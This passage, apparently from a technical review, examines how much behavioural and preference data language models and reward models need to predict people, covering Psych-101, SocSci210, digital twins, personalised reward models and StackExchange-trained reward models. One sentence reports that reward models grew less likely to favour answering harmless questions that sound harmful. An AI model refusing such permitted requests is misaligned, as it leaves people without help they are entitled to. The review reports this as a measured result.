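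Model size mattered most for the types of experiment least covered by the training data. Psych-101 contains many repeated gambles, and on new experiments of this type the eight models all scored between 0.32 and 0.38. On a mixed group of seven experiments, mostly about language and attention, they scored between 0.14 and 0.49.

Fine-tuning could even make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in another and must respond to the colour of the print. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's error on this task from 0.28 to 0.63 nats, while the 14-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.21 to 0.15.

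On average, fine-tuning helped all eight models with the new experiments, but starting with a better model often helped more. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models in total, including some from two other families. All 14 did better on known experiments than the best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, but only three did better than it on new experiments. To predict behaviour in a new kind of experiment, a developer would usually have done better to use this larger model without fine-tuning than to fine-tune a smaller one on ten million choices.

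### Unseen studies and partly seen studies

The experiments in Psych-101 mostly concern learning and decision-making, and in many of them participants try to give a correct answer rather than express a preference. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a dataset on attitudes, SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 survey experiments in the United States. In a typical study, each participant reads one of several texts and then answers questions such as how willing they would be to have a partner from the opposing political party. Each person gave about seven responses on average, compared with 178 in Psych-101.

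Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on this dataset and called the results Socrates. They report that fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers by 26% on studies absent from the training data and by 71% on unseen conditions, meaning new texts in studies that the model had partly seen. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones, as a share of the full scale. If every prediction on a scale from 1 to 7 is one point too high, the distance is one sixth, or about 0.17.

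The two percentages come from different models and training methods. The 26% is for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on people's answers. The 71% is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on both the answers and explanations of them written by another language model. The table compares results for the same Llama model trained without the explanations.

| Test | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
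|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% |
| Unseen questions in known studies | 0.224 | 0.125 | 44% |
| Unseen conditions in known studies | 0.219 | 0.077 | 65% |

The pattern holds in this fairer comparison, although the tests still draw on somewhat different sets of studies. Fine-tuning helped about twice as much when the training data included answers to the same question under other conditions, partly because the task is then easier. If reading a different text changes people's answers only slightly, a model can do well by predicting the answers people gave after reading the other texts, without accounting for the new text's effect.

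The 30% improvement on unseen studies is also partly due to Llama's poor starting point. Before fine-tuning, its distance was 0.219, worse than the 0.203 from spreading predictions evenly across the scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a distance of 0.174 without fine-tuning.

How much the models could still improve is unclear. Kolluri and colleagues estimate the best achievable distance by resampling the real answers, which gives 0.125 for unseen studies and 0.090 for unseen conditions. But the fine-tuned model reached a distance of 0.077 on unseen conditions, so these figures are not strict limits. They also seem high. SocSci210 averages about 480 responses per combination of question and condition, and resampling that many answers would typically move the distribution by only about 0.02. The estimates would make sense if they came from much smaller samples. Otherwise, the models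 are further from the best achievable distance than they appear.

On unseen studies, fine-tuning improved the predicted distributions but made predictions for individuals slightly worse. Llama's individual accuracy, which gives partial credit for close answers, fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. To see how this can happen, suppose people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to answer 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale. Predicting 4 for everyone gets the distribution wrong but misses each person's answer by only 0.67 points on average. Predicting 3, 4 and 5 equally often gets the distribution right, but the average miss rises to 0.89 points. The second approach is more useful for forecasting survey results, and the first for an assistant serving one person. When Kolluri and colleagues instead trained the model to tell different people's answers apart, its individual accuracy rose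 to 72.6%.

Kolluri and colleagues also varied the share of participants used from each training study, from 1% to 50%. The gains levelled off at about 10%, or roughly 190 people per study, both for new people in known studies and for unseen studies. They suspect that larger models could benefit from more participants.

### Measuring the value of variety

Both scaling experiments found that adding people to the same studies soon brings little improvement. Neither measured how much adding new studies would help, because every subset of the data covered all the training studies. Oh and Gobet call the benefit of adding studies "unmeasured" but suspect that it is larger than the benefit of adding participants.

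Psych-101 already has the data to test directly whether variety matters. A researcher could train one model on 21 people from each of its 160 experiments and another on 338 people from each of ten of those experiments. Each model would learn from about 3,400 people, so a difference in how well they predict unseen experiments would mainly reflect the variety of the training data. Repeating this with 20, 40 and 80 experiments would show how performance scales with the number of experiments. The researcher would also need to vary which experiments each model saw, since ten gambling studies are less varied than ten studies of unrelated tasks.

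The comparisons within SocSci210 suggest that such a curve would depend heavily on how closely the new experiments resemble the old ones. Training on the same question under another condition improved the model's predictions far more than training on 170 other studies.

Combining datasets may not help if they record different things. Oh and Gobet tested Socrates on Psych-101 and found an average error of 8.65 nats for its Qwen version, far worse than guessing. They argue that learning how groups answer surveys does not prepare a model to predict one person's responses over a series of trials, and can even interfere with it. But an error that large means the model gave people's actual responses a probability of about 1 in 6,000. In tasks with two options, it was probably predicting some other kind of output. The result may reflect the format in which Socrates learned to answer more than its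 knowledge of people.

### Pretraining as a substitute for behavioural data

Before fine-tuning, Llama had an error of 0.58 nats on Psych-101, close to the 0.56 of cognitive models that researchers had designed for each task and fitted to people's choices. During pretraining, Llama had learned to predict text, which presumably included many descriptions of what people choose and why, as well as psychology textbooks and papers.

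The value of pretraining varies greatly between tasks. The table gives errors in nats for two Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning on Psych-101.

| Task | In Psych-101 | Guessing | 0.6 billion parameters, before and after | 14 billion parameters, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product from expert ratings | Yes | 0.69 | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.19, 0.08 |
| Money now or more money later | Yes | 0.69 | 0.77, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.44 |
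| Gambles with possible losses | No | 0.69 | 0.57, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.50 |
| Working out which object a word refers to | No | 1.39 | 1.50, 1.21 | 0.97, 0.80 |

On the expert ratings, the larger model did much better than the smaller one before fine-tuning, but only slightly better after it. For choices between money now and later, neither model was better than guessing until it was trained on behavioural data, and size then made no difference. In the word game, which was not in the training data, the larger model did better without fine-tuning than the smaller one did with it.

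This makes it hard to say how many choices a model needs. Psych-101 contains about 254 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas developers pretrain large language models on trillions. Counting only its 10.7 million choices therefore leaves out most of the data Centaur learned from. The count also applies to only one starting model. In the Qwen3 family, fine-tuning on the same data reduced the error by 0.203 nats for the smallest model and by 0.138 for the largest, because the largest had less left to learn.

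Pretraining plays a similar role to the BEAST theory in the experiments on gambles, where a network first trained to imitate BEAST needed far fewer real choices. But BEAST's assumptions are explicit, so a researcher can work out where they might fail, which is harder with a language model because nobody can list what it has learned about people from text.

An experiment that counts as "unseen" because it is missing from Psych-101 may still be described in the model's pretraining text. The Stroop effect, for example, appears in most introductions to psychology. Madden argues that language models predict behaviour by interpolating from the text they were trained on, and are most likely to succeed with widely discussed phenomena. She concludes that Centaur's results should count as evidence only about the kinds of task it learned from. That seems too strict, because Centaur improved on Llama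 in logical reasoning even though both had the same pretraining. But her argument does mean that success on a famous laboratory task is weak evidence that a model can predict behaviour in situations people rarely write about.

### Why a helpful assistant predicts people less well

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by post-training it, which includes teaching it to follow instructions and solve problems correctly. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects a model's predictions of human behaviour. They used a new dataset, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. It has 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101 but only 2.4 times as many responses, and it covers a wider range of tasks, ages and nationalities.

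In almost every comparison, models predicted people's responses less well after post-training than before. Binz and colleagues report effect sizes, the average difference divided by the variation in the data. These averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. The effects are small but have grown over time. Across successive generations of Qwen models, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 to 0.04, then 0.13 and 0.16, even though the underlying pretrained models kept getting better at predicting people.

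Post-training often makes a model more confident, which would raise its error even if it still picked the right option. Binz and colleagues checked for this and found that overconfidence could not fully explain the results. They suggest that a pretrained model may also have learned people's rules of thumb and systematic mistakes from text. Post-training may overwrite these because it rewards correct answers. The effect was largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

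A developer who builds a preference model from a post-trained assistant may therefore lose some of the benefit of pretraining and need behavioural data to restore it. In some cases, such data can improve predictions by more than post-training worsens them. On Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama did, with an effect size of 0.28. This is about twice the average decline from post-training, although the two effects were measured on different tasks and models.

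Binz and colleagues also gave models each participant's age, nationality, education and other details when available. This had almost no effect on predictions for individuals, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. The same was true in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

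## How many people, and how much about each

An airline that wants to know how many passengers would pay for extra legroom could ask 1,000 passengers about one flight each, or ten passengers about 100 flights each. Both surveys produce 1,000 choices, but a tall passenger who pays on one flight will probably pay on the next, so her hundredth answer adds little to what the airline knows about passengers in general.

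Statisticians convert such data into an equivalent number of independent choices. If each person makes *n* choices, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

independent choices = total choices / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 100 choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so 1,000 choices from ten people give as much information about the population average as 48 independent choices. If half of all passengers would pay, the airline's estimate would typically be off by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if it asked 1,000 people once each. Asking the same ten people about more flights hardly helps, because their answers can never give more information than 50 independent choices (ten divided by 0.2).

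Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result for reward models. They bound the gap between a model's average error on its training comparisons and its average error across the whole population. With many raters (the people who judge the responses), the bound is roughly

gap ≤ √(2 × ln(2/δ) × (*W*/*n* + *B*) / *m*)

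Here *m* is the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons from each. *W* is how much the error varies within a typical rater's comparisons, and *B* is how much the average error varies between raters. Adding comparisons per rater reduces only the *W* term, so for a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. For example, suppose errors lie between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 0.05, a fifth of it between raters. At 95% confidence, the full bound is 0.27 for ten raters with 100 comparisons each and 0.02 for 1,000 raters with one each.

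An assistant that serves one passenger needs repeated choices from the same person. The correlation between a person's choices makes repeats redundant for estimating a population average, but it also lets one choice predict the next. With *n* choices per person and a correlation of ρ between them, lasting differences between people account for *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) of the variation in their average answers, and chance accounts for the rest. In the airline's data, the share from lasting differences is 20% with one choice per person, 71% with ten and 96% with 100. A survey of 1,000 people who answer once therefore gives an accurate average but a very unreliable record of each person. It also can't show whether people who pay for legroom tend to pay for direct flights too, so a model couldn't use it to predict one choice from the other.

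### Interviews and digital twins

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict their survey answers. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

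| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's demographics was barely more useful than knowing nothing about them. The interview added 9 points.

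The study first became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, though it is sometimes mistaken for the share of correct predictions. This ratio makes weak models look better than they are, since always guessing the most common answer would score 75% in the current data. Completeness distinguishes models better because it counts only the improvement on a naive guess. If people's own consistency is taken as the ceiling, completeness is 5% for demographics, 50% for the interview, and 67% for the interview and survey together. The true ceiling may be higher. If all the questions were yes-or-no, people's 79.5% agreement with their own earlier answers would be consistent with a ceiling of up to 88%.

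An interview much shorter than two hours may be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of conversation gave three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that the model relied more on facts about the person than on how they spoke. The interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

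Information about other people helped too, but only when combined with information about the person. The researchers trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% when it also had each person's interview and survey answers. A version trained with only demographics reached 62.2%.

None of this information improved predictions of what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error in the games was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the average choice. People's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between the two sessions. The model's predictions were closer than people's actual choices to those that earn the most. For an assistant that spends its user's money, a short record of purchases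 may therefore be more useful than two hours of conversation.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found similar limits with digital twins, which are models that answer questions as a particular person would. Their 2,058 participants, also in the US, spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and other subjects. The twins predicted answers to 88 of these questions, which came from behavioural experiments and a study of prices. With partial credit for close answers, the twins scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for participants answering the same questions again. The twins closed 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency, less than the 67% in Park and colleagues' study, even though that study used a harder baseline, the most common answer.

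Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen ways of building the twins, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Nearly all the twins shared many of the remaining errors. When asked to estimate how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of twins correctly answered 54. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would prevent a flu with a 10% risk, but only 4% of twins refused it. In a guessing game, the twins always used the best strategy, but only about 30% of people did. Building another 2,000 twins the same way would repeat these errors, because the errors come from the language model and not from a shortage of participants.

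Later studies have changed the data used to build twins. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also includes people's answers to the 88 test questions in the twins' data, so researchers have to test those twins on new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses existing socio-economic data on subjects such as employment, family and use of time, which saves the cost of questioning people just to build twins. Its goal is twins that are realistic enough to be useful, on the view that no set of inputs captures a person completely.

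### Which facts to collect, and how many people to simulate

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured how much a longer profile improves predictions. They gave eleven language models different shares of the available facts about a person, from none to all, and had them predict the person's preferred party, attitude to immigration, view of religion, or reaction to the collapse in the share price of the Chinese coffee chain Luckin. For party preference, there were 100 facts per person. Adding them 20 at a time changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by +26%, +12%, +9%, −1% and +4%, each relative to the step before.

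The gains shrank partly because a small share of the facts contains much of the useful information. Wang and colleagues scored every fact in the three survey tasks by how much it reduced uncertainty about the answer. The top fifth contributed about half of the total, and the bottom half contributed 15% to 22%. A random half of the facts captured 44% to 47% of the information, while a half chosen to favour the more informative ones captured 79% to 86%. These shares are approximate, because facts that overlap, such as income and education, are each counted in full. Finding the informative facts requires a sample of people whose answers are known. A developer could survey a few hundred people thoroughly and then ask everyone else only the most useful questions.

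Better predictions about individuals did not always make the predicted distribution of answers across the population more accurate. In 26% of the steps that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, one improved while the other got worse. In one case, a Qwen model received more facts about people's backgrounds and its accuracy on immigration rose by 9%. But the share of people it expected to call immigration's effect "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, when the true share was 31%. The total variation distance, the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real distribution, grew from 0.20 to 0.22. On unseen studies, fine-tuning on SocSci210 had improved the predicted distribution but made predictions about individuals worse.

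The predicted distribution of answers stopped improving after about 50 to 100 simulated people and remained some distance from the true one, whereas samples of real answers kept getting closer as they grew. Simulated people share the biases of the model that produces them, so adding more of them does little to correct those biases.

### Who is in the data, and what they can choose from

Collections of comparisons differ greatly in how many people they include. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list the figures for HH-RLHF, PRISM, and their own dataset, Community Alignment. The last column of the table converts these figures into independent comparisons using the formula above, assuming a correlation of 0.2 and that everyone contributed equally.

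| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 570 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 6,100 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 17,000 |

Under this assumption, PRISM contains about ten times as much information about average preferences as HH-RLHF, with a sixth as many comparisons. The conversion also assumes that each dataset is a random sample of the people who will use the model, and none of them is. HH-RLHF is entirely in English and PRISM is 99% English. Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. It also has 2,582 prompts with judgments from at least ten people each. In the other two datasets, only one person judged each prompt, which makes it hard to tell disagreement between people from one person's careless answer.

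Even a varied group of people cannot reveal a preference if the options they compare are too similar. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If a developer's model writes only secular replies, the comparisons cannot show who wanted a religious one.

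Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem by surveying 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person chose between responses to everyday requests. The responses differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, or whether they put security or self-expression first. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses independently, which is how developers usually produce the options for raters, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response.

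Next, the researchers tested whether models could learn these preferences from PRISM's prompts. They had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favours one kind of value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the trained models beat the untrained ones at expressing the favoured value only about as often as expected by chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the trained models then beat the untrained ones about 70% to 90% of the time.

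The prompts and the raters' values were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the options. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, near-identical options are an extreme case of poor coverage, because the responses hardly differ in the feature that matters. The artificial rater agreed with human labels on only 78% to 86% of a test set, and it applied one value to everything, which few people would do. The experiment shows that near-identical options can hide a preference, but it doesn't show how many comparisons from real people would be enough to learn that preference once the options vary.

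### People missing from the pretraining text

Some populations appear far more often than others in pretraining text. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models will make up for this imbalance without extra behavioural data. They first tested 85 small models that had the same design and pretraining text but differed up to 100-fold in computation. The models predicted how groups in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Error fell steadily as computation grew, and computation explained 85% of the differences in error between models.

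They then tested 35 existing models with up to 70 billion parameters. Scores on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and mathematics, explained 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The more often a country's largest cities appeared in a sample of the pretraining text, the better benchmark scores predicted accuracy for that country, with a correlation of 0.7. A developer can therefore expect a generally better model to predict Canadians' answers better, but has little reason to expect the same for Pakistanis.

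More computation can still help for such countries. Among the 85 controlled models, error for Myanmar fell reliably as computation grew. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much computation would bring it close to zero, which looks optimistic. They assume that every tenfold increase removes the same amount of error until none is left, which would not happen under a power law. They also take the rate of improvement from the small models and the starting point from the larger ones. They advise treating such extrapolations only as rough magnitudes.

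More computation helped less with forecasts about individuals. In *Americans' Changing Lives*, a study that has followed the same people since 1986, the models predicted a person's answers in 2019 from their earlier ones. The best model was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation, and that accuracy would never exceed 77%. Larger models also brought little improvement in several psychological experiments that involved unusual differences between people, such as whether a participant had amnesia.

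### Learning about a new person from a few choices

A service with a million users cannot interview each of them for two hours. Personalised reward models need less information from each person because they assume people care about the same features of an option and differ only in how much weight they give to each. A flight's score might depend on its price, duration and comfort, with different weights for a student and a business traveller. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one such method, LoRe, which keeps the Bradley–Terry model but gives each option a separate score for every user.

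The training data must come from many people, because the model learns the features from how those people disagree. For a new user, the features stay fixed, and the model only has to estimate one weight per feature.

Barreto and colleagues tested this design with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned its own features from about 61,000 comparisons. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten examples. The new model adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more brought only small gains. Its accuracy also rose with the number of raters in the training data.

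These numbers are roughly what one would expect from counting the possible users. Thirteen likes or dislikes allow 8,192 different users, and each comparison can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying a user with certainty takes at least 13 comparisons. Barreto and colleagues' raters never contradicted themselves, but if a real user gave the wrong answer 12% of the time, each comparison would carry about half as much information and the minimum would be about 28. A model can predict many of a user's choices before it has identified the user exactly.

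The training data must record who made each comparison. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model, which treats all raters as one, and then adjusted only its final weights to each new user. With ten comparisons, the adjusted model did no better than the unadjusted one, apparently because it had not learned the features on which people differ. A developer who discards the raters' identities cannot expect to recover individual preferences later by adjusting only the final weights. Following the advice to collect one comparison per rater gives the most reliable estimate of average error, but a model needs several choices from the same people to learn which preferences go together.

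Tests on other data suggest that a handful of comparisons can help. *P-GenRM* (2026) gives a language model a few of a user's past choices and has it predict others. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI responses, accuracy was 59.8% with one past comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The margins of error are about 2 points, so accuracy could still rise slowly beyond three. Adding 50 prototypes, each representing a type of user, raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 67.5%, while 100 or more did slightly worse than 50. Using information about similar users as well as a person's own choices seems to improve predictions, but by much less than the third comparison did on Chatbot Arena.

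Other methods can use more data from each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on 100 or 150 comparisons from each earlier user, then uses up to 50 from each new one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for each person instead of a single set, so the model can represent how uncertain the estimate is after a few choices. An assistant could use that range to decide when to ask its user a question.

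All of these methods depend on the shared features. If none of the training comparisons included a religious response, the model will have no feature for religion. A new user who prefers religious responses could then make hundreds of choices between secular ones, and the model would still have no weight to represent that preference.

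## Reward models trained on up to millions of comparisons

Between 2017 and 2023, the number of human comparisons used to train a leading reward model grew from hundreds to over a million. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips with only about 900 comparisons of short video clips. For *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries and found that each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, going from 65,000 comparisons to a million would add only about 4 points. Bai and colleagues (2022), who built HH-RLHF at Anthropic, also found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 (2023) on more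 than a million comparisons of its own and reported that accuracy had not yet levelled off. Each team measured these gains in-distribution, on comparisons from the same collection as its training data.

Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues (2021) first trained their models on votes from public forums in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. This step, called preference model pretraining, reduced the number of human comparisons a model needed afterwards. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. They point out that the early work had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested its models only in-distribution.

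### How often people agree

Agreement rates between people give a rough idea of the noise ceiling for reward models that don't know who is judging. OpenAI reported that the people who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. By the same arithmetic as for people who judge a pair twice, an agreement rate of 73% puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, and a rate of 63% puts it between 63% and 76%. An accuracy of 72% could therefore be close to the ceiling on one dataset and well below it on another.

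Models from 2024 predicted the votes of the general public poorly. Frick, Li and colleagues assembled 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. On the harder prompts, the best predictor they tested, a panel of language models acting as judges, matched 68.6% of votes. Always picking the longer response matched 59.8%, and five reward models did worse, including one with 340 billion parameters. On questions with verifiable answers, the longer response was correct only 46% of the time. A reward model could therefore score fairly well on public votes by learning to prefer longer responses, even though length has little to do with quality.

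### Fifteen million votes from one forum

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to physics. Visitors vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one, which the researchers counted as an extra vote. In each comparison, two answers to the same question had different vote totals. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 1.5, 7 or 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on the data once and, during training, tracked its error on public tests made up mostly of AI responses, which differ greatly from forum posts.

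The effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

- Planted flaws. One response contains an inserted factual error, or reads well but is incomplete or off-topic. The error fell as a power law on all three tests of this kind, for every size of model.
- Correct answers. One response solves a problem in mathematics, programming or science, or follows precise instructions, and the other does not. The largest model's error fell on all six tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on others, including a set of hard science questions. The smallest did not improve on any.
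- Subjective preferences. A person or an AI judge simply picks the better response. No model's error showed a lasting fall.

The results for correct answers suggest that a model needs knowledge as well as preference data. StackExchange votes can teach a model to favour correct answers, but it can't apply this if it can't tell whether a program works. It may then rely on some other feature of popular answers, which would explain why more data made the middle model worse on the hardest questions.

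More data did weaken one such shortcut, which is to prefer the longer answer. On StackExchange, the longer of two answers tends to win. Early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of the comparisons where the longer answer won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one did. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Nearly all of the model's slow improvement on the whole test set therefore came from the minority of comparisons where the shorter answer won.

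Despite these gains, the models did worse late in training on harmless questions that sound harmful, such as one about weapons in a video game, because they became less likely to favour a response that answers them.

Wang and colleagues also describe a "moment of epiphany" at about 12.6 million comparisons, when the largest model's training error suddenly dropped. They think the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. If so, a developer who stopped at ten million comparisons would have missed it, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single drop in one training run.

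### Why more votes did not predict subjective preferences

The three subjective tests had very different judges: visitors to Chatbot Arena, expert annotators following guidelines (the HelpSteer2 dataset), and the language model GPT-4. On all three tests, the error soon stopped falling as the data grew, and sometimes it rose.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is largely style. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, whereas Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted responses. To check this, they added length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases to the formula that converts a difference in scores into a probability, then fitted the weights of these four features to each test. If a test's judges favour length, the adjusted formula adds that preference to the prediction, so a model no longer loses accuracy for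 lacking it.

Controlling for style made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 tests but hardly any on HelpSteer2. It also revealed a benefit of model size, as the largest model now did better than the middle one except on GPT-4's judgements. But the error still didn't fall with more data, which the researchers call an open question. Style can't explain this on HelpSteer2, since controlling for it had so little effect there.

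Overconfidence might explain the rising error, since it worsens negative log-likelihood even if accuracy stays the same. But the adjusted formula also rescales the model's scores to fit each test, which should correct for overconfidence, and there was still no trend.

The models had not reached the noise ceiling on Chatbot Arena votes either. A 7-billion-parameter model matched 62.8% of the votes after training on 800,000 StackExchange comparisons. The largest WorldPM model matched 68.3% after further training on 800,000 comparisons from other sources.

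A mismatch between what StackExchange users and the test judges value fits these results better. In one experiment that supports this explanation, the reward models picked the best of 256 responses. An AI judge told to value concise answers rated the picks increasingly highly until the reward models had been trained on about 10 million comparisons. Another judge, whose instructions did not mention conciseness, rated the largest model's picks highest after only 0.6 million. StackExchange users presumably also differ from the test judges in other ways, such as how much they care about a friendly tone, and the four style features would not capture those differences. If this explanation is right, a sample of the test judges' own comparisons should help more than another 15 million votes.

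### Pretraining on votes, then learning from fewer comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by training the models further on three datasets of comparisons between AI responses. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained on the forum votes. The table gives the average benefit of training on the votes first, in percentage points of accuracy, over the 18 reward-model tests they report.

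| Dataset | Comparisons | Benefit, 7 billion parameters | Benefit, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The votes helped most when there were few other comparisons, much as imitating BEAST helped a network most when it had seen few gambles. A 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on the votes and then trained on only the 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons did better on 13 of the 18 tests than one trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons without the votes. When neither model was pretrained on the votes, the HelpSteer2 model did better on only seven. The two datasets also differ in quality, because people judged the responses in HelpSteer2 and a language model judged those in UltraFeedback, so these results show only roughly how many comparisons the votes can replace.

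Pretraining on the forum data added 0.6 to 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena votes. The models had therefore learned something relevant to subjective preferences, even though the pretrained models' own predictions of those preferences had stopped improving. The gain was much smaller than on many tests with correct answers.

### The source mattered more than the topic

Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums. They also tried the mathematics section of StackExchange alone, and the Quora data without comparisons whose votes contradicted an existing reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

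| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

RewardBench covers conversation, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench covers similar subjects and tests whether a model detects errors in content. With the same number of comparisons, the choice of forum changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Restricting StackExchange to mathematics, training only on programming questions, and giving more weight to rare programming topics each made almost no difference.

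Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are the same across domains, but a narrower conclusion seems safer because votes from Reddit and Quora users transferred much less well. StackExchange has strict moderation and a shared idea of a good answer, which its members apparently apply to both algebra and Java. Two answers to a mathematics question can differ in correctness, clarity, completeness and relevance, and those differences also matter in a conversation about travel. In terms of connectivity, comparisons within one subject still vary the right features.

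The size of the vote gap between the two answers mattered little. A model trained on comparisons with a gap of one or two votes did about as well as one trained on gaps of 11 or more, except on RewardBench, where it scored about 5 points lower.

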